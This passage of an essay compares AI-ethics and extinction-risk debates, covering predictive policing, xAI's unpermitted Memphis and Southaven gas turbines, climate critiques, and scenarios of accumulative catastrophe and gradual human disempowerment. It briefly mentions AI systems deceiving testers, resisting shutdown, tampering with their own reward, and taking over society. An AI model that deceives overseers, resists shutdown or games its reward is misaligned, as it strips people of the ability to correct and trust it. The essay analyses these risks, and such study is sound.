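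The example of the 21 people from group A raises the question of who owes what to whom. Courts usually award reparations against an identifiable wrongdoer, and a 22-year-old applicant has not wronged anyone. Davis and colleagues reply that structural disadvantage rarely has a single culprit, and that no option is neutral because a system that does nothing about inequality helps to preserve it. This argument justifies acting on inequality, but it doesn't show that job applicants should bear the burden. The case for reparation is stronger when an institution repairs damage it did itself. A company that turned away women for ten years could pay to train and recruit women, and a police force could clear the records of people it searched unlawfully. Aurora Zhang's *Redress and worldmaking* (2023) examines different approaches to algorithmic reparations in housing. Zhang finds the reparative approach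 compelling but notes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are.

The law is a more immediate obstacle. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that many laws prevent institutions from collecting data on race or sex, or from considering either in important decisions. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, which is close to what they propose for Amazon. They want governments to reconsider such laws. Until that happens, employers can still drop criteria unrelated to the job, recruit more widely, or abandon a tool, because none of these requires them to treat individual applicants differently by group.

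Repair also depends on knowing who belongs to which group. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants are from group A and 20 from group B, and a system guesses each person's group correctly 90% of the time. It will put 26 people in group B, eight of whom are from group A. If a company reserves eight posts for group B and fills them from that list, two or three will probably go to people from group A. Asking applicants directly would be more accurate, though some might lie. Davis and colleagues also want to correct for combinations of race, gender, age and disability, but six yes-or-no traits produce 64 groups, too many for reliable statistics in a workforce of 100. These problems are more a reason to use broad categories cautiously than to prefer fairness to repair, since auditors who test for bias face them too.

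People who worry about extinction may ask how theories of repair apply to harms that have not happened yet. Past injustice is a better guide to who is likely to suffer than to whether a machine will seek power. But Lum and Isaac's warning was also based on a model. They did not have PredPol's real predictions, and The Markup confirmed the pattern of targeting only five years later. Critics who accept that kind of evidence can't reject arguments about future AI merely because those arguments rely on models, although Lum and Isaac had much better data to start from. Once someone else has estimated the danger, theories of repair can help people decide whom to protect first and whether to build a system at all.

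### A faulty proxy and a badly specified goal

Predictive policing is also a simple example of a problem that safety researchers study. The police want to know where crime will happen, but as Ensign and colleagues point out, PredPol can only predict where people will report or discover incidents, because it only has data on those incidents. Similarly, someone who trains an AI system on human ratings wants it to be helpful but rewards it for answers that raters like. In both cases, the system can do better on the measure while doing worse at what people wanted. Predictive policing adds a further danger because the system's decisions change the data that people use to evaluate it.

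Alignment in the usual sense would not satisfy Davis and colleagues. Software that measured crime perfectly and sent patrols where the police chief intended would be aligned with the chief. A resident could still object that the police put too much effort into drug possession and too little into domestic violence, or that the neighbourhood needed a youth centre more than another patrol. Better data can't settle that disagreement, which is about what the police should try to do.

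The comparison is weaker for loss of control. PredPol had no aims of its own and no means of resisting correction. Ensign and colleagues could model its errors with an urn of coloured balls and propose a remedy without looking inside the software, and Los Angeles could stop using it. The history of predictive policing therefore gives no evidence about whether an AI system would deceive its testers or resist shutdown. It does show that a faulty measure can stay in use for years even when the software does not resist correction, because companies earn money from it and police trust the numbers.

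## The xAI data centre in Memphis and the climate argument

Polluting industries tend to locate in neighbourhoods that already have them. Southwest Memphis, Tennessee, where most residents are Black and many are poor, already had a steel mill, an oil refinery and a gas power plant, according to *Musk Mucking Up Memphis*. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre there to run Grok. The company powered it, and later a second one, with gas turbines that had no air pollution permits. Critics who connect AI to climate change cite the case as an example of the harm the AI race causes. Federal lawyers have cited the AI race in court to defend the turbines.

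### From Memphis to Mississippi

The neighbourhood closest to the first data centre, Colossus 1, is Boxtown, which freed slaves founded in the 1860s. Parts of South Memphis have cancer risks four times the national average, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), whose lawyers represent the civil rights organisation NAACP. The area also led the state in emergency visits for asthma, as Wittenberg (2025) reported in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*, and xAI was running 35 turbines there without the usual pollution controls.

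Officials said an exemption let xAI run the turbines without permits for up to 364 days. An NAACP lawyer replied that no such exemption exists for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines with equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. xAI said the site would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to WREG, a local television station.

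That month the company also began planning a larger plant to power Colossus 2, its second data centre. Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator of its plans on July 25. Four days later the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile" because they would stay on trailers and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months. xAI had 18 turbines on the site by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by the following April. By July 2026 there were 59, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026).

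The NAACP sued in April 2026. xAI replied that mobile turbines are exempt and that it had relied on the regulator's letter. This excuse is reasonable for the first few months but poor for the turbines xAI added in 2026, because the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had restated in January that such machines need permits, as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports.

In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit. It accused the NAACP of endangering national security, and said the military version of Grok had helped American forces attack 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon official added that stopping the turbines would threaten American leadership in AI, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven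 lawsuit* (2026). Coleman (2026) describes the department's move as an aggressive new strategy to protect data centres' electricity from citizen lawsuits.

Attempts to have the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines dismissed have so far failed. On October 19 the court ruled that the government cannot dismiss a citizens' suit on its own authority (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). Four days later the government filed a complaint asking for much the same power (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). On October 30 Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke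 the law, and her ruling was still the latest on November 22 (Earthjustice, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*). Neighbours of the Memphis site have also brought a class action (Akers, *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center*).

The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI gets permits and installs pollution controls. It also seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation a day, a year without permits would cost xAI at most $45 million. The company spends billions on data centres, so an order to install controls would probably matter more than the penalties.

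### Measured and feared pollution

The neighbourhoods nearest Colossus 1 have no permanent air monitors, so researchers have had to infer changes in air quality from other evidence. The most detailed study is *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, by Namuun Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis. Researchers at the University of Tennessee separately analysed satellite data for TIME. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reports estimates for Southaven based on company data and the type of turbine.

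| Site | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Computer model using emissions that xAI reported | Fine particles up about 1% |
| Colossus 1 | Satellite data before and after September 1, 2024 | No significant change in fine particles |
| Colossus 1 | Two days of measurements on the ground, June 2025 | Close to the model's predictions |
| Colossus 1 | Satellite data before and after June 2024 | Nitrogen dioxide up 3% on average, with peaks near the site up 79% |
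| Southaven | Calculation from xAI's data or turbine type | 4,400 to 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year |

The two satellite results are compatible because they concern different pollutants. The turbines emit far more nitrogen oxides than fine particles, so an increase in nitrogen dioxide should be easier to see. The results also cover different dates. Wittenberg (2025) reports in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that xAI applied for permits in the winter, six months after it started running the turbines. If so, the "before" period of the University of Memphis comparison includes some of their pollution, which makes the change look smaller. The 79% rise, however, is in peak readings, and satellites measure gas through a whole column of air, which can differ from what people breathe in the street.

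De Chant (2025) reports in *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* that tests for the city found no dangerous level of ten pollutants, though the NAACP's lawyers objected that the tests left out an important one.

The measured harm from Colossus 1 therefore seems small. A 2020 review by the epidemiologists Chen and Hoek found that death rates rise by about 8% for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. A 1% increase from the American limit of 9 micrograms is about 0.1 micrograms. In a district where 100 people die each year, that would mean one extra death about every 12 years.

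Southwest Memphis was already over the pollution limit. If officials consider only what each new plant adds, they can approve a fifth small polluter as easily as the first, and the same families will breathe the pollution from all five. Reparative justice offers a reason to consider the total instead. Táíwò's claim that risk still follows patterns set by empire applies fairly literally to a neighbourhood founded by freed slaves and later surrounded by industry.

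The reassuring studies cover only the first site. At Southaven, 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743, according to the NAACP. The turbine figure assumes that they run at full capacity, so it is an upper estimate, not a measurement. xAI's subsidiary has modelled a future set of turbines with proper pollution controls, which would emit only about 425 tons. Pollution from that plant would still exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometres away. Regulators use these levels to decide which projects need closer study, so exceeding one does not prove that anyone will fall ill.

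Some effects on the neighbours don't depend on the measurements. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs to sleep, and a couple five and a half miles away invite relatives over less often because they fear for their health. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, but they describe harms that are already happening.

The racial pattern is real but easy to overstate. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black, but this figure excludes the Mississippi side of the border, where the turbines are. Southaven, a suburb on that side, is more racially mixed.

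### Klein's three-legged stool

The writer Naomi Klein, who co-directs the Centre for Climate Justice at the University of British Columbia, uses Memphis as evidence for a larger argument about the AI economy, which she describes as a "three-legged stool" of technology firms, fossil fuel companies and the state. She made the argument in an interview for Reframing Impact, a 2026 series that the AI Now Institute published with two partners before the AI summit in India.

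In Klein's account, gas producers, technology firms and politicians each get something they lacked from the others. Gas producers, worried that solar power had become cheaper than gas, gained data centres as new customers. Technology firms had built more capacity than private customers would pay for, so they turned to governments, including armies and police forces. Politicians got investments to announce, which is easier than planning an economy without fossil fuels. The arms race sustains this arrangement because each country and company builds its own copy of much the same thing. Musk had been the world's best-known green entrepreneur, and Klein considers his gas turbines proof that a company cannot both stay in the race and keep its climate promises.

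The gas plant in Southaven serves the interests of xAI, the federal government and the gas industry. xAI burned gas because it wanted power quickly, the government defended the turbines because the army uses Grok, and the gas industry has a valuable customer in the plant. The NAACP's lawyers calculate that the plant would release 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year if it ran full time, WPLN reports. That is about 0.4% of US emissions from burning natural gas.

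However, the government is less united than Klein suggests. The EPA restated the rule that the NAACP is trying to enforce, although it later joined the attempt to end the suit, and a federal court has twice refused to stop the case. The AI race also explains why xAI is in a hurry better than it explains why the company chose gas. Turbines on trailers can start within weeks, whereas a grid connection can take years, but Microsoft, which is in the same race, agreed in 2024 to buy power from a restarted nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. If companies choose gas because it is fast, governments could change their choices by enforcing permits and connecting clean power faster.

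Klein's claim that there is "no market" for what the companies have built is harder to defend now that engineers rely on AI agents for much of their work. From her point of view, this demand makes the problem worse, because data centre construction is less likely to stop by itself.

She says less about extinction, though she mocks the wish "to summon a digital god". Musk is the link between the doom story and the turbines, since he signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI that July. Someone who believes that AI could destroy humanity may decide to build it before a less careful person does, and then he needs as much electricity as anyone else building it. Most people who signed the letter did not draw that conclusion, and a real pause would have meant fewer turbines.

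### Schütze on "AI futurism"

Paul Schütze, a philosopher in Germany, thinks AI affects the climate crisis through the ideas people hold about it as well as the electricity it uses. He uses the term "AI futurism" for the belief that AI will inevitably transform society and that technology will eventually solve the climate crisis. Companies spread this belief when they advertise AI as a climate solution. Schütze thinks critics and regulators also spread it, without meaning to, because they too treat AI as what will decide the future. He calls all this activity "a busy distraction from the planetary reality". In the summer of 2023, American cities opened cooling centres to prevent heat deaths, and that September the European Commission declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

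This differs from the distraction argument of 2023. Schütze accepts that governments can regulate AI and the climate at the same time, but he argues that people stop thinking of some options. He borrows an example from the media scholar Orit Halpern, who studied lithium and copper mining in Chile's Atacama Desert. Mining companies use algorithms to find the last small deposits and to save water. The desert's resources are still finite, but people start discussing how to extract them more efficiently and no longer ask when to stop.

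The Memphis example works well for companies that promise endless optimisation, but it fits doom stories badly because MIRI is asking governments to stop building advanced AI, which is the kind of option Schütze thinks AI futurism hides. His evidence also consists mostly of slogans and policy documents, which cannot show that anyone who heard about AI came to care less about the climate. The surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues reported suggest the opposite, since respondents ranked AI below climate change, though ministers may have different priorities.

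### The global scale

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency projects that their annual use will reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is growth of about 16% a year.

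An average kilowatt-hour releases around 450 grams of carbon dioxide worldwide. At that rate, data centres caused about 220 million tons of emissions in 2025, out of some 38 billion from all energy use. This leaves out the emissions from making chips and buildings. The same Southaven plant looks very different on a global and a local scale:

| Comparison | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Data centres' share of world electricity, 2025 | 1.7% |
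| Data centres' share of world electricity, 2030 | 3% |
| Data centres' share of energy-related carbon dioxide, 2025 | 0.6% |
| Southaven plant's share of energy-related carbon dioxide | 0.02% |
| Southaven plant's nitrogen oxides, compared with the next-largest industrial source around Memphis | 6 times as much |

Klein says that people can either give up fossil fuels or cover the world in data centres, but "can't do both". This is too strong for the world as a whole. If every data centre closed tomorrow, more than 99% of energy emissions would remain, and so would most of the work of replacing fossil fuels. Schütze writes that he would rather imagine a world without AI than one that is two or three degrees hotter, but giving up AI would do little to prevent that warming. Klein's claim is more plausible for the United States. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency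 expected data centres to cause nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand by 2030. To meet that demand, the United States may well keep old coal plants open or build new gas plants that run for decades.

AI could also reduce emissions, for example by helping grid operators handle wind power or factories waste less heat. The agency estimated in its report that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times what data centres are likely to emit. That figure is what is possible, and nobody has measured savings on that scale. Companies would have to adopt the applications, some would use the savings to produce more, and AI can also help them find oil.

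Klein accepts that AI has good uses in climate work, but says they depend on small, carefully prepared data sets, not giant data centres. That is true of many current uses. Size may matter if large general models speed up research on batteries or fusion, though it is too early to say how much.

Even a large benefit might not reach the people who are harmed, and world averages would not show whether it did. A more efficient factory in Germany would not clean the air in Boxtown. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be underwater by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm caused by ever larger English language models.

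### Climate warnings and AI warnings

Schütze warns of global crop failures and "existential threats ahead", so, like Drage, he cannot consistently object to AI warnings just because they concern the future. He could still argue that they have weaker support than climate warnings, because scientists have measured warming for more than a century and can check their models against it, while the argument about AI takeover depends partly on systems that do not exist yet. This is the plausibility claim, which weakens as evidence of deceptive or uncontrolled AI behaviour builds up.

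Climate campaigners have had an argument similar to the one between Whittaker and Hinton. In *Climate Change Isn't the First Existential Threat* (2019), the Black American writer Mary Annaïse Heglar objected to environmentalists who called warming the first such threat, because slavery and Jim Crow had already threatened the existence of Black Americans. She wanted the movement to learn from people who had faced such threats, not to worry less about the climate. A critic of AI could likewise object that some people's catastrophes are overlooked without denying that a new one is possible.

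The climate scientist Michael Mann argues that "doomism", the belief that it is too late to act, can delay action as effectively as denial. This is a good objection to anyone who presents an AI catastrophe as certain, but a weak one to MIRI, which publishes its forecast to make governments act.

### Neighbours and safety campaigners

Klein calls the fight against data centres "the most unifying struggle I have ever seen in my life", because it brings together workers, environmentalists and people from different parties. People who fear extinction are possible allies too, since they also want to slow construction. Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to connect the two causes. In December 2025, he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, a few months before his panel on AI's existential threat.

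Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, argued in 2025 that fears about AI's water use are mostly mistaken. He found a large error in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in a comparison between a data centre's water use and a city's, and Hao acknowledged it. People who want the public to take AI risk seriously have a reason to correct such errors, because a campaign that relies on them is easy to discredit. But people who live near a data centre are unlikely to become allies if they mainly hear that their worries are exaggerated.

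The two groups would also accept different settlements. Proper pollution controls in Southaven, or solar panels and batteries, would satisfy many of the neighbours but would not make Grok's successors safer, while a strict licensing law for advanced AI might leave the turbines running. Local victories can also move a project without stopping it. After Memphis residents fought the first turbines, xAI put the next ones across the state line. Someone who fears extinction would consider a data centre just as dangerous in the next county, but Klein, who says that people save the places they love and never the whole world, may still consider a local victory worth having.

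The NAACP's lawyers counted the turbines from aerial photographs, and journalists used thermal cameras on drones to show which ones were running. Inspectors enforcing an international limit on AI training could use the same methods to check whether a data centre was operating, so the lawyers may have helped safety campaigners, though neither group planned it.

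## Safety research that counts social harm as a path to catastrophe

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that people can work on present harms and existential risk at the same time. Some safety researchers go further and argue that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe, by weakening the institutions that help a society survive a crisis. If they are right, someone who cares only about preventing extinction still has a reason to fight deepfakes and corporate influence over governments. But critics may worry that, on this argument, justice matters only because it helps prevent extinction.

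### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could ruin humanity's future. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor. She wants to end the separation between the two kinds of risk, which she illustrates with Hinton's remark about Gebru.

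Her main illustration is set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

1. AI assistants run homes, offices and city services. Personalised propaganda and deepfakes become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
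3. Democracies and dictatorships alike expand surveillance, and citizens start to censor themselves. AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order.
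6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why interactions between the harms matter. Suppose a shock too large for society to survive has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. If each of four harms halves society's resilience, and so doubles that chance, the four together raise it to 1.6%.

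| Harms | Chance of collapse each year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5% |
| One | 0.2% | 10% |
| Three | 0.8% | 33% |
| Four | 1.6% | 55% |

The first harm adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk and the fourth adds 0.8, though each alone would be equally minor. A regulator who examined them separately would underestimate all four. Removing any one of them would halve the risk.

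Step 6 is the weakest part of Kasirzadeh's scenario. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic shows that a shock can spread, not that the damage would be permanent. Connections also help recovery, because a country that still has electricity can send engineers to one that doesn't. Kasirzadeh leaves the probabilities to later research and says only that there is no inherent reason to consider this path less plausible than the decisive one.

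### Institutions that stop needing people

Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) it may keep getting richer while it stops serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well largely because they could not function without human work and thought.

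In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A commuter can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. If AI does that work more cheaply, she loses her wages. Companies will then produce for whoever can still pay, which may increasingly mean other automated companies.

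Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems write, spread and respond to most cultural material, a destructive ideology could survive without any human followers.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state with "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need public support even less.

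The state could protect people from the economy by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for everything they buy, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the solution to the economic problem relies more on a political system that is itself getting weaker. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the state. The Justice Department's defence of xAI's turbines is a small example of the government protecting a company from its neighbours because the company is useful to it, although the courts have so far resisted.

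This story omits much of the standard argument for existential risk. Nobody has to build a machine with hostile aims, and each AI system can do exactly what its owner wants, so Thorstad's and Gallow's doubts about power-seeking don't apply. It still requires very capable AI and people failing to stop the process. Some proponents think the outcome is likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and then dies out at 50%.

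A critic could fairly object that being needed has never been enough to protect people. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, and women's unpaid care sustained economies for centuries while women couldn't vote. Workers gained protection when they could withhold their work, and when law and public opinion supported them. Many states also support pensioners who pay little tax, so some people are protected without being needed. Norway remained democratic after it discovered oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Good institutions may therefore last longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

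"Gradual Disempowerment" sets aside, in a footnote, the question of whether existing institutions are just. This leaves a gap, because a state can serve its average citizen well while serving some groups very badly. The paper compares humanity's possible future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing but who have little influence over the states they live in. For the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, that disempowerment has already happened. People who have lived with it may know more than AI researchers do about which treaties, land rights and courts help a people keep some control.

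Other researchers have adopted both ideas, sometimes as though they were one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a single category for "gradual or accumulative loss of control", which it defines by weakening resilience, but its main example is an economy in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford to live. The two problems need different remedies, since backup power stations would help in a blackout but not help people whose government no longer needs them.

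### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios treat society as a passive victim. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but in his view they ignore feedback that would slow it down. For example, layoffs can lead to strikes, which can lead to laws that protect jobs. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023.

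Jedlička also expects AI to create political camps. People whose income depends on AI companies may defend them, and so may some people who have grown attached to AI companions. Others will lose their jobs, or resent machines that tell them what to do, and may organise against AI. The results will vary from place to place. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has more control over its companies, so Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

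Even partial resistance can make a large difference. In the calculation above, if people respond to each harm by restoring half the resilience it destroyed, the risk after four harms is about 0.3% a year instead of 1.6%, and 15% over 50 years instead of 55%.

Jedlička overstates how passive these imagined societies are. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the problem and still fail to cooperate. His historical examples also partly support their theory. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, who lost. Hollywood writers won some protections because the studios still needed them. Resistance seems to work best while employers and governments depend on the people resisting, which is a reason to organise early.

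He concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt interrupted it. He also concedes that past societies did not have to correct their mistakes in the presence of AI more intelligent than they were. He shows that the gradual scenarios leave out important possibilities, but because he gives no probabilities, he does not show that those scenarios are unlikely.

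His term "social singularity" means a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it arrives. A doom narrative could therefore lead people to prevent the event it predicts, and the AI companies' warnings of September 2026 might have that effect. Such a narrative could also provoke violence or make people give up.

If resistance slows the slide towards disempowerment, then unions and groups like the NAACP are already doing safety work, whatever they think of the extinction argument. This is probably the best argument that the two causes support each other, and it doesn't require the critics to change their minds.

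### Justice as a means to survival

Critics can accept all this and still dislike this reason for caring about injustice. A city might treat tuberculosis in its prisons only because the disease could spread to everyone else. Prisoners with tuberculosis would benefit, but those with diabetes would get no treatment because diabetes isn't contagious. Similarly, if safety researchers oppose discrimination only because it could destabilise civilisation, they will ignore any discrimination that couldn't.

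Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Deepfakes could qualify if they drive women out of politics or destroy trust in elections. A hiring tool that rejects people with facial palsy almost certainly doesn't, because it harms too few people to bring down a government. Whittaker's objection to caring about a harm only once it threatens the privileged also applies here.

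The reasoning can even favour injustice. If unrest turns a blackout into a collapse, a government could reduce the risk by treating protesters fairly or by arresting them early. Kasirzadeh would reject the arrests, since surveillance and lost rights are among the harms in her scenario. But someone who judged policies only by the probability of collapse would have to compare arrests with fair treatment, and might find arrests more effective in some countries.

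A person can avoid this by having more than one reason to oppose a harm. Most doctors who treat infectious prisoners also think prisoners deserve medical care. A safety researcher can oppose a biased hiring tool because it is unfair, and oppose mass disinformation both because it is unfair to its victims and because it makes every crisis harder to manage. The accumulative argument then adds to the case for justice without replacing it. Whether someone also values justice for its own sake becomes clear when money is short and the only projects left to fund have no connection to survival.

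### Attempts to join the two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the image of hostile ethics and alignment camps is largely a stereotype, though they find real differences. Alignment researchers generally think that uncontrollable AI is possible, while ethics researchers mostly think it very improbable for the foreseeable future. Alignment research also tends to count everyone's interests equally and to include future generations, whereas ethics research gives priority to those who are worst off. Because of this difference in values, two people could disagree even if they agreed on every probability.

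Both camps nevertheless distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility, blame competitive pressure for many problems and support much of the same regulation. They also worry that design flaws will be hard to remove later. Bristow and colleagues propose five ways to build on this:

- set up institutions with separate teams for separate concerns;
- work together on specific policies, such as restrictions on deepfakes;
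- test disputed claims with evidence;
- say publicly when the other side is right;
- give the public more say in how companies govern AI.

Narayanan did the third and fourth when he abandoned the distraction argument. But some critics reject bridge-building, and others want alignment researchers to admit first that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. The subject was so sensitive that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who commented on drafts.

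In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in the journal Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called for "sociotechnical" safety research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that worked on harms from current products. Predictive policing illustrates their point. The harm depended partly on what officers did with the forecasts, which no test of the software could have revealed. In November 2023, Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The idea also has support among researchers of social harm. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*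 puts the editorial first on its reading list.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to show that the field was already broader than its reputation. On November 1, 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. This produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After screening them all, they kept 383 and sorted them by the risks they addressed:

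| Risk, from most to least studied | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on blurred or mislabelled pictures |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a model made a decision |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system has to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries something dangerous while learning |
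| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters a picture to fool a model |
| Changing conditions | The world no longer resembles the training data |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research continues the ordinary work of engineers who make aircraft and power stations reliable, and that people who doubt the extinction argument should feel welcome in the field.

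The search terms explain some of this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search was bound to find many papers on noisy data by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also leaves out most preprints and all of the online forums where people discuss extinction. The breadth they found is mostly technical. A classifier that works on blurred pictures may still misclassify Black applicants, and few of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study mentioned harm to people. Safety research therefore covers much more than extinction, but not necessarily the harms that concern the critics.

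The largest attempt at a common front is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 22, 2025, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon signed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). So did Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. By the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute had collected almost 65,000 signatures, including those of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever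 to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the signatory Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland with a long record in climate justice, who said she wanted AI "that serves dignity and justice". The demand for public support also addresses Schuster's complaint that humanity never consented to superintelligence. In the institute's poll of Americans, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% could include people who have no opinion or would accept a regulated race.

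The coalition is so broad because the statement contains only one demand. Bannon and Robinson can both sign it without agreeing about reparations or policing. The institute's announcement does not name Gebru, Bender or Whittaker among the signatories. The ban would leave most of the gradual danger in place. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could happen without any single major advance in AI, and systems far short of superintelligence produced Grok's images and PredPol's forecasts.

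### Remedies that help both causes and remedies that conflict

Both camps could most easily support independent audits and liability, but they would still have to agree on what auditors should look for. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes two American approaches. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem and called for independent audits. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, but of precautions against catastrophe. A combined audit is possible, though a company would probably need two teams of specialists to pass it.

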